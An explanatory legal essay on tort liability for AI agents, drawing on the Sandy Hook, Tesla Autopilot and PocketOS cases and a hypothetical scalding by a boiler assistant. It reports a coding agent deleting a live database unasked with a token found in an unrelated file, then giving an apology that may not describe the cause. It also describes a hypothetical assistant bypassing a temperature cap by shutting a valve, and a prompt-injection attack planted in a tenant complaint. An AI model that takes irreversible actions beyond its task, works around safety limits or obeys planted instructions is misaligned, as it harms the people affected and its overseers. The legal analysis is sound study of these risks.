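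The judges refused to extend negligent entrustment that far. They accepted that some groups, such as young children and blind people, are unfit to drive, so lending a car to any of them may be careless even if the lender knows nothing else about the person. But the families did not claim that most buyers of such rifles, or most young men, misuse them. They relied on the small share of buyers who have sons they might let use the rifle, and the much smaller share of those sons who commit murder. Palmer concluded that the families were in effect arguing that every sale of such a rifle to a civilian is careless, a claim other courts had already rejected.

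Some states allow a claim when the seller has reason to believe that the buyer will pass the thing on to a specific, unfit third person, as when a parent buys a gun for a child standing at the counter. The court did not have to decide whether Connecticut would allow such a claim, because nobody alleged that the defendants knew anything about Adam Lanza.

### Why the marketing claim survived

The families also sued under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act. They cited advertisements that called Remington's rifles "the ultimate combat weapons system" and one that showed a rifle with the words "Forces of opposition, bow down." They alleged that Remington was promoting the weapon to civilians for attacks on their enemies, and that this influenced Adam Lanza, who chose it over the handguns, shotgun and bolt-action rifles he could also have used. They said fewer people would have died if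 he had used a different weapon.

Four of the seven judges let this claim go forward. They reasoned that Connecticut law forbids advertising that encourages violent crime, and that a person injured as a result can sue without having done business with the advertiser. They also held that the state law was "applicable" to gun marketing within the meaning of the federal exception, although the state law does not mention guns. The families' separate claim under the same Act, that merely selling the rifle was unfair, came too late because the last sale was more than four years before the suit.

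So the families could go ahead without proving that Remington knew anything about either Lanza, because this claim concerned Remington's own advertising. They would still have had to prove that the advertising contributed to the attack, which looks difficult. No jury considered that question. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal in November 2019, and in February 2022 the families settled for $73 million, which the bankrupt company's insurers agreed to pay. The settlement does not bind other courts or establish that the advertising caused any deaths.

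An integrator that sold the boiler assistant with the slogan "Never let a safety prompt slow you down" would invite a similar argument. The sister would have to show that the slogan led the landlord to turn the safeguards off. Some states' consumer laws would not help her, because they limit such suits to customers.

### Handing an agent down the chain

*Soto* suggests asking at each handover what the supplier knew about that recipient. The table applies this question to two handovers in the boiler case and to a developer that supplies an individual user directly. The examples are invented.

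| Handover | Probably too general | Probably specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to integrator | Some customers build careless products | This customer wrote to say that it had removed its temperature cap, and that two tenants had since been scalded |
| Integrator to deployer | Some landlords neglect their buildings | This landlord told the sales staff that nobody answers alarms at night |
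| Developer to individual user | Some users harass people | Three complaints named this user and attached the messages |

The integrator will often be easier to sue than the developer. Its staff may have visited the building or configured the assistant, and the customer may have told them something relevant, as Wilson told the Vermont salesman about the driving tests. A developer, though, may supply thousands of businesses that signed up through a web form. In 2015 a federal judge in Colorado rejected the theory that selling hazardous goods online, without any personal contact with the buyer, is negligent entrustment.

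Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases. The university adapts it carelessly, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

The developer can also argue that it did not hand over anything dangerous. A model that only writes text becomes a danger to someone in a shower after the integrator connects it to a boiler. This argument is weaker for a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, which is already dangerous when the developer supplies it. Section 390 is also harder to apply because it covers chattels, and access to a model over the internet is not a physical object. Section 308 avoids this problem because its full text also covers letting someone take part in an activity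 under the defendant's control.

The sister may not need negligent entrustment. The Sandy Hook families had to fit their case into an exception because Congress had barred most other claims against gun companies. AI companies have no comparable protection, so she could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use what each company knew about its customer as evidence of carelessness.

### Whether software can be an entrustee

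The landlord probably did not entrust the boiler to the assistant in the legal sense, though in everyday language we would say it did. Section 308 is about a "third person" and section 390 is about supplying something for "the use of another", and software is neither. Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, supports the same conclusion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which requires two persons who both agree to the relationship. A comment in the same Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also concludes that current agents cannot form a genuine agency relationship.

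They nevertheless think that a company can be liable for negligent selection if it picks an AI agent carelessly, and for negligent supervision if it fails to watch the agent. Both terms describe an employer's carelessness in hiring and overseeing staff. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement of Agency, a person who conducts an activity through a human agent is liable for harm caused by that person's own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Vicarious liability, by contrast, does not require the employer to have been careless.

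Section 7.05 applies to the landlord only by analogy, because software is not an agent in this sense. Section 307 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies more directly. Under it, a person is negligent if they use an instrument, "whether a human being or a thing", that they know or should know is too incompetent, inappropriate or defective to be safe. A jury could ask whether a careful landlord would have put this assistant in charge of this boiler, without having to decide what kind of thing an AI agent is.

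Suing for ordinary negligence instead of negligent entrustment may help the injured person. In a 1920 Connecticut case, a security company had given a loaded pistol to an employee, who later picked a fight with a customer's night watchman and shot him. The entrustment claim failed because no evidence showed that the company knew or should have suspected that the employee was reckless. If a court treated the assistant like that employee, the landlord might escape liability by showing that nobody had reported trouble with it. Under ordinary negligence, the sister could still argue that a careful landlord would have tested the assistant first.

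Hiring is an imperfect model for choosing software in other ways too. Gabison and Xian point out that an agent's behaviour can vary when someone gives it the same instruction twice, so a single successful trial is weaker evidence than a passed driving test. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well when agents act at great speed and scale. For both reasons, limits set in advance matter more than supervision afterwards.

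The assignment can also be careless. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which methods are acceptable. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, as Gabison and Xian concede, but a deployer can rule out the obvious dangers. Gabison and Xian would treat the choice of the first agent as a matter of selection. If that agent then picks other agents for parts of the job, they think the deployer's responsibility for those choices is more likely a matter of supervision.

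### Access that a developer can withdraw

A car dealer who learns after a sale that the buyer is a drunk can do little about it, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a dangerous customer's account. If it doesn't, it resembles a rental company that can immobilise its cars remotely but lets a customer keep driving after the police have called about him. Section 308 suits this situation because the supplier still controls the thing. Each day of continued access is arguably a new decision to supply, which a jury can judge by what the developer knew that day.

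A plaintiff in California is relying on a similar idea in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), where her first claim is negligent entrustment. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used the chatbot to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She also accuses OpenAI of failing to act after several warnings about him, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026).

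These are allegations, but the warnings separate Doe's case from *Soto*. Remington had never heard of Adam Lanza. If Doe's account is right, OpenAI had been warned about this user and could have cut him off. The type of harm may be a bigger problem for her, since negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical injury, and much of what the reports describe is harassment and humiliation.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no user accounts to close. It decides once, usually without knowing who will download the model, so an entrustment claim has no particular recipient to focus on. The injured person would have to argue that some downloaders were bound to be dangerous, which resembles the argument that failed in *Soto*. Negligent entrustment therefore exposes a developer to more liability for giving a model to one dubious customer than for giving it to everyone. Ordinary negligence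 can correct this imbalance, because a jury can consider whether publishing the weights was careless given what the model could do.

Developers sometimes give a model's weights to a named recipient. In one of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a developer considers its model too dangerous to release and gives a copy to an outside firm for testing. A malicious insider at the firm steals the copy and uses it to hurt people. If reasonable checks would have revealed the insider, the developer may be liable in negligence.

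### Whether suppliers must vet their customers

Sellers of ordinary goods do not have to investigate their customers. Comment h to section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010) acknowledges that some people will drive their new cars irresponsibly or use guns for crime. It still advises judges not to let every claim that a shop should have screened its buyers go to a jury, because these sales are a normal and accepted part of life. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether a customer has a valid licence.

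This is consistent with *Vince*, where there was evidence that the dealer already knew about the missing licence. But it gives AI companies a strong argument, because they sell a general-purpose product to millions of people, nearly all of them harmless. A duty to investigate every customer would be expensive and intrusive, and it would shut out people who cannot easily prove who they are.

Ramakrishnan accepts much of this. He cites the comment himself and would not hold a developer liable merely because its model taught someone to code who later became a thief. But he rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the AI industry, that developers owe nothing for foreseeable misuse. He argues that even when a model works exactly as its maker intended, the developer can be careless in giving it to someone who plainly lacks the skill or the goodwill to use it safely. A better design would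 not help if the dangerous ability is also the useful one. A chemical supplier can be careless in the same way when it ships a pure, correctly labelled poison to the wrong person.

American law already expects more care from people who hold exceptionally dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. That case was about how a laboratory secured its anthrax, but the same concern applies to choosing who may have it.

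Under the Hand formula from negligence law, whether a developer should screen applicants can depend on the model. Suppose one in 20,000 unscreened applicants would use a powerful hacking model to disable a hospital's equipment and cause injuries worth $5 million. An identity check that costs $50 per applicant and stops 60% of these people would prevent an average of $150 of harm per applicant, three times its cost. If the model only drafts emails and the chance of a similar disaster is one in two million, the check would prevent $1.50 of harm per applicant, and a developer could reasonably skip it.

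### What screening does to a developer's exposure

Developers have begun to restrict access to dangerous capabilities without waiting for a court to require it. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber for people who want to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and some security researchers can apply for an invitation-only tier. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it added safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model. Ramakrishnan describes tiered access as a middle option between publishing a model's weights and keeping them closed.

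Screening should lower a developer's exposure in most cases. It keeps some dangerous people out, and it gives the developer evidence of reasonable care if one gets through. A criminal who passes a sound check with a stolen passport is a much weaker basis for a claim than one who registered under an obviously false name. (Whether the criminal's own act relieves the developer is a matter of superseding cause, the subject of *Benavides*.)

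But a developer that screens applications, flags one as suspicious and approves it anyway has created the evidence of knowledge that was missing in *Soto*. Ramakrishnan worries more generally that tort law discourages companies from investigating risks, because a record of known dangers can support a claim for punitive damages as well as compensation. A company might therefore decide that it is safer not to screen applicants.

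Not asking questions may make sense for a supplier of an ordinary product, but it is risky when the product is dangerous, because the jury can find that failing to ask was itself careless. Ignorance protects a supplier only if a reasonable supplier would not have known either.

A developer that volunteers to screen users may also take on a duty to do it properly. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task that protects other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no obligation to take it on. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim. But a careless check usually leads to liability only if it made matters worse than no check at all, if someone relied on it, or if the developer had taken over a duty that another party owed to the victim. A hospital might meet the reliance condition if it postponed a security update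 because a developer had promised to keep its hacking model away from strangers.

The legal rule can also affect which safeguard a developer chooses. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests or verify users' identities before unlocking a capability. If the developer were liable for its model's behaviour as though the model were a careless employee, it would have a reason to prefer refusals, even where identity checks prevented as much harm or more. Liability would depend on how the model responded to a request, and an identity check happens before the request reaches the model. Ordinary negligence gives the developer no such reason, since the jury considers everything the developer did, including whom it gave access to.

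## Benavides v. Tesla: when a later person's fault relieves the maker

A company accused of carelessness often argues that someone else's later act caused the harm. Tesla argued this after a customer using its driver-assistance software hit a parked car in Florida and killed a woman standing near it. A Miami jury assigned most of the blame to the driver but still held Tesla liable for about $243 million.

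### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S to help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Its Autopilot system combined cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Under industry guidance, the driver of such a car must watch the road throughout. Autopilot needed far more supervision than an AI agent does, but the case is useful because the driver's supervision failed.

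The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the facts, most of them undisputed. On 25 April 2019 McGee was a few miles from home on a two-lane country road with Autopilot on. The software had limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. It struck the Tahoe, which hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

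McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also knew that Autopilot would not stop for signs. But he testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" and expected it to brake for a parked car.

McGee had a record of not paying attention. When a driver ignored repeated prompts to hold the wheel, the car shut Autosteer off for the rest of the trip, which the lawyers called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around the shutoff by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again with Autopilot back on. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

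### The dispute over the cause

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, and The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* (2026) says he had already settled. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters. She sent the strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn to trial.

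The plaintiffs' experts faulted the car's design. Tesla told drivers in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let them use it on a road like Card Sound Road. By 2019 Cadillac already had a system that worked only on approved roads. The experts also thought the car did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that a warning or automatic braking when it detected the Tahoe could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. One of them, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have locked Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns, or explained to the driver why each one had happened.

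In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause. He had driven that road dozens of times and had always braked for the stop sign himself. For the last twenty seconds before the crash, his hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla said that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped for a vehicle parked off the road in those conditions, and that only the Cadillac restricted where drivers could use a driver-assistance system. The Tesla had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

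Tesla had a good point about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs could point to McGee's 23 strikeouts and his testimony that he relied on the car to avoid collisions. Bloom decided only that a jury could reasonably find for either side. She cited a Florida Supreme Court decision that an act need not be "the exclusive or even the primary cause" of an injury to be a proximate cause.

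### Tesla's share of the damages

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) breaks down as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | $59.00 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
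| Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129.00 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which makes $242.57 million. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share.

In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

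Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive award limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be $127.7 million. The limit comes from a Florida statute. If it were three times the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million punitive award would fall below it. Tesla argues that the US Constitution requires a lower limit, equal to its share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punitive damages when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

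The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). A decision that only reduced the punitive award would not change the division of fault. If the judges instead held that McGee was the sole cause, the case would become a precedent in makers' favor.

### The same-risk test

Section 442 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six things for a court to consider in deciding whether a later act is a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier careless party of liability. They include whether the later act caused a different kind of harm from the one the first party had risked, whether the act looks extraordinary in hindsight, and how blameworthy the later person was. The list leaves a lot of room for argument, while sections 447 to 449 are more definite.

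| Later act | Usual effect on the first careless party |
|---|---|
| Carelessness that a reasonable person would not find highly extraordinary | Still liable (section 447) |
| A deliberate wrong or crime that the first party had no reason to expect | Relieved (section 448) |
| Any act, even a crime, if the likelihood of it is what made the first party careless | Still liable (section 449) |

The 1910 Kentucky case *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* illustrates the first two rows. A railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol in the street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, because somebody was likely to light a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. Under section 449, the first party may remain liable even if the later act was deliberate. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after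 several break-ins cannot avoid liability by blaming the next burglar, because burglary is the risk that locking the door is meant to prevent.

Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010) reduces all this to one test. When someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm, the first party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. The same limit rules out liability to the neighbour who broke an ankle after steam from the shower set off the fire alarm.

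Under this test, it was hard for Tesla to win by arguing that McGee's fault was a superseding cause. The plaintiffs said the design was defective because it encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, and McGee's inattention was an example of that danger. Tesla's better argument was that he was reckless and would have driven this way in any car. If so, Autopilot made no difference, the claim fails on cause in fact, and the court need not consider superseding cause.

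### From all or nothing to percentages

Superseding cause used to matter more. Under the traditional rule, each party that carelessly caused a single injury could have to pay for all of it. A judge who thought a manufacturer was only slightly to blame had to choose between making it pay for everything and letting it pay nothing, and superseding cause was one way to let it pay nothing.

Comparative fault allows answers in between. The *Benavides* jury could regard McGee as twice as responsible as Tesla without excusing Tesla. It could also give him a percentage although he was not a defendant. (States differ on who bears the share of a party who can't pay, which matters in the later example of a $3 million injury.)

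Some courts no longer apply the doctrine of superseding cause when the later act was merely careless. The Connecticut Supreme Court abandoned it for such cases in *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), in which workers fell after roof brackets gave way, but kept it for deliberate wrongs, crimes and forces of nature. The US Supreme Court refused to drop the doctrine from maritime law in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996). An oil tanker had broken away from its mooring, and its captain got it clear of the immediate danger but later ran it aground through extraordinary carelessness. The companies responsible for the mooring owed nothing for the loss of the ship, even if they had been careless.

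A company can still avoid all liability, even in a state that divides fault by percentage, because the jury assigns percentages only after it finds that the company's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

### A deployer who approves without reading

Suppose the integrator had designed the boiler assistant to ask the landlord's caretaker to approve every significant change. After three months the caretaker is getting sixty requests a day and approving each one within a second or two, including the one that leads to the scalding.

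The integrator will argue that a person authorised the change. But people tend to stop reading messages that are nearly always harmless, and under section 447 predictable carelessness is not a superseding cause. If the integrator was careless to rely on an approval step that people were likely to ignore, the caretaker's inattention is the risk that made relying on it careless. The log of one-second approvals would serve the same purpose as McGee's strikeouts. The sister's lawyer would ask why the integrator did not send fewer requests, pause the assistant after a run of instant approvals, or cap the temperature.

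The landlord would probably still bear a share, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work. The size of that share might depend on how the request was worded. Anyone who reads "Raise hot water to 85°C" should be alarmed, but even an attentive caretaker would learn almost nothing from "Optimise heating schedule".

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that when an agent plans its own steps and creates other agents to carry them out, the user, deployer and developer may all escape liability, because each can say that they did not foresee what happened. They propose that courts treat the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind it.

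The law on warnings gives some support to the broader claim that a user can never be a superseding cause if the design hid the agent's steps. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning normally cannot be the proximate cause of an injury if the consumer never read it, but there is an exception when the maker's own fault kept the consumer from reading it. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* relied on this exception because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen. By the same reasoning, a company should not be able to blame a user for missing something that its own product concealed.

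This goes too far as a flat rule, though. A user may carelessly give a dangerous job to an agent whose steps are invisible, or may know from experience that the agent makes serious mistakes. Such a user should bear a percentage of the fault, and in an extreme case the user's conduct might be a superseding cause. The integrator's defense would be strongest if a caretaker read that the water would reach 85°C, understood that it would burn someone, and approved the change anyway.

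### An integrator who removes a safeguard

Suppose the developer supplies its model with a default setting that requires a person to confirm any action affecting physical equipment, and the integrator switches the setting off because customers find it annoying. The developer will say that the model was safe when supplied.

The closest cases concern factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine because the gate got in the way of production, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. A jury put 40% of the fault on the manufacturer, but New York's highest court threw out the verdict. The court held that a manufacturer need not design a product so that nobody can defeat its safety features, even if it could foresee that someone would try.

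The same court was less favorable to manufacturers in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A shop had taken the guard off a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost part of his arm. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using a machine without its guard, even if the alteration rules out a design-defect claim.

Both cases are about products, but they suggest how a jury might see the developer. If the developer made the confirmation setting hard to disable and explained clearly what it was for, the integrator looks like the employer in *Robinson*. A developer that offered a one-click switch, and saw a third of its customers use it, is in a weaker position because it designed the product to be altered in this way. It may also be able to see on its own servers which customers have switched the setting off.

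Published weights are a harder case, because the developer can't stop anyone from training the safeguards away. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that someone else altered the model. But if releasing the model was careless because people would strip out the safeguards, section 449 would prevent their conduct from excusing the developer. The injured person would first have to prove that the release was careless, and *Robinson* suggests that showing alterations were foreseeable is not enough.

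### A criminal who hijacks the agent

An agent receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and current models cannot reliably tell the two apart. A criminal can therefore plant a command in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. In the boiler case, someone with a grudge against the tenant might send in a complaint that includes what looks like an order from the landlord to run the boiler at full heat.

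The companies would start with section 448, since the hijacker committed a deliberate wrong. But the section does not protect a party who should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a person. Security researchers have warned publicly about prompt injection since 2022, so an integrator whose agent reads messages from strangers would struggle to claim the danger was unknown. The integrator need not have foreseen the exact wording of the hijacker's message. If letting an outsider's message change the temperature without a cap or a human check was careless, then hijacking is one of the hazards that made it careless, and section 449 applies.

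The harm must still be of the kind that made the conduct careless. If the integrator's only mistake was to store tenants' phone numbers insecurely, that mistake would not make it liable for the scalding, because the risk was a loss of privacy.

The developer's liability is more uncertain, because no known technique stops every attack and negligence law does not require the impossible. A jury might ask whether the developer tested for planted instructions and told its customers how often they succeeded. If it had told them that one attempt in fifty got through, and the integrator connected the boiler anyway, more of the fault would belong to the integrator. Vetting customers could have mattered in a case like *Soto*, but it does little here because the hijacker may not have an account.

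How much the sister collects also depends on whether the jury can assign a percentage of fault to the hijacker. If it assigns 90% to someone the police never find, she may collect very little. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a stranger had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park, and the Florida Supreme Court refused to let the negligent companies reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. In 2023, Florida legislators changed the rule for cases in which someone lawfully on a property sues its owner or operator over a third party's crime. The jury in those cases must now consider the criminal's fault too.

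### When the agent finds an unexpected route

Sometimes no later person is involved, and the company argues instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. In a variation on the boiler example, the integrator does cap the temperature. The assistant can't raise it, but notices that a separate valve is mixing cold water into the supply and shuts the valve. The sister is still scalded.

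The assistant is not a person, so its decision is not a third party's act under sections 447 to 449. A court would more naturally treat the decision as the behavior of the integrator's own product. The integrator could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that depends on how generally one describes the harm. The sister's lawyer would say that an assistant controlling hot water might make it too hot. The integrator's lawyer would describe the valve, the cap and the chain of reasoning that connected them, which together sound like a freak event.

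Judges usually favour the general description when a physical injury is of a foreseeable kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, it exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, although nobody could have expected an explosion. An American court reached a similar result after a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

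Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, worries that many claims will never reach a jury. In the United States the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and in some states, including New York, the judge may ask whether this particular injury was foreseeable. In Abungu's example, a hospital agent wrongly gives a heart patient's operation a low priority, and the patient dies. The developer could say that the error came from an unpredictable interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the case before a jury considers whether the developer was careful.

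Under Abungu's proposal, judges in such states would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether its developer owed a duty. In states that presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons, judges would need an extraordinary reason to do so, such as a serious risk to national security. Oregon and other states that in effect assume foreseeability at this stage would not need to change. Juries everywhere would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether its carelessness was a proximate cause.

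The justification is that developers choose to build systems they can't fully explain or predict because such systems perform better, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. This is a persuasive reply to a developer that says it had no idea its agent might do something strange. It is less convincing as a claim that developers had alternatives. The more transparent methods Abungu mentions, such as simple decision trees, could not do most of what agents do, so the choice is often whether to build an agent at all. That seems more like a reason for strict liability than for adjusting one part of negligence law.

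The proposal would also do little to settle disputes over inattentive deployers and hijackers, which mostly concern proximate cause. Abungu thinks juries already decide proximate cause fairly, but Gabriel Weil wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability there too, and to ask whether the developer could have anticipated the general type of risk.

### The worry about unlimited liability

Abungu's categories cover almost everything that can go wrong with an agent. If every injury in them is foreseeable as a matter of law, developers lose their best chance of ending a weak case early, and they may settle claims they would have won. Dilan Esper, a practising lawyer, and Gregory Keating, a law professor, object on principle to a duty that ignores foreseeability, because nobody can guard against a danger they could not have known about.

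Abungu replies that the proposal covers only personal injury and that foreseeability would still matter later in the case. A developer could win by showing that it had tested and monitored its agent carefully. This answers the objection of principle fairly well, but not the practical objection about cost, since a developer may have to go to trial to show how careful it was.

Tesla also argues that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few people to take more risks, and that a company that pays for those people's accidents has a reason to leave the feature out. The argument has some force, since an integrator might drop its approval step if careless approvals only led to lawsuits. But an integrator that removed the step without replacing it would usually be easier to sue, because the jury could compare its product with safer ones that kept a human check.

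Comparative fault also limits what a company pays for other people's mistakes, at least in states where it owes only its own share. Tesla's share of the compensation was a third of the loss, but punitive damages raised the total it owes to almost twice the entire loss. Much of the industry's alarm about *Benavides* is therefore about punitive damages. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its supporters can introduce it again.

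## The PocketOS deletion: a coding agent, its vendor and the company that used it

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The deletion injured nobody, and PocketOS got its data back about two days later. The case is still useful because two of the companies involved described it publicly in some detail. The harm from coding agents will also often be of this kind, lost data and lost money.

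Four companies were involved in the deletion. Anthropic, the developer, trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere, the integrator, makes Cursor, the coding tool that ran the model as an agent. PocketOS was the deployer. Railway, the cloud host, stored the database and ran the system through which the agent deleted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists PocketOS as both a deployer and a harmed party, so PocketOS's own conduct would be an issue in any claim it brought.

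### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers never see, when it ran into a credential mismatch (a login error). Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) on Railway.

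To do this the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

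Crane found that the volume's backups were gone too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

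He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Cooper got in touch on Sunday, and both men said Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent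 that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The agent's account of the deletion got the most attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems like this one generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so a fluent apology may not describe what led to the deletion. A court would learn more from the agent's session log and Railway's record of the request.

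### Who could have stopped it

Each company could have prevented the deletion or made it less harmful.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful token was sitting in an ordinary file | PocketOS | Keep tokens in a protected store that the agent cannot read |
| A token for managing domains could delete databases | Railway and PocketOS | Railway: offer narrower tokens and explain them. PocketOS: check what the token allowed |
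| The agent responded to a login error by deleting storage | Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible |
| The agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task | Anysphere | Ask the user before the agent uses a password or token it has found |
| The deletion took effect immediately | Railway and Anysphere | Railway: delay it, or require a person to confirm. Anysphere: block such commands |
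| The newest copy that PocketOS could reach was three months old | PocketOS and Railway | PocketOS: keep recent copies with another provider. Railway: tell customers promptly about its off-site copies |

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, and that he would never have stored this one if Railway had warned him. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admitted, however, that Railway's website had not made the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the job needed.

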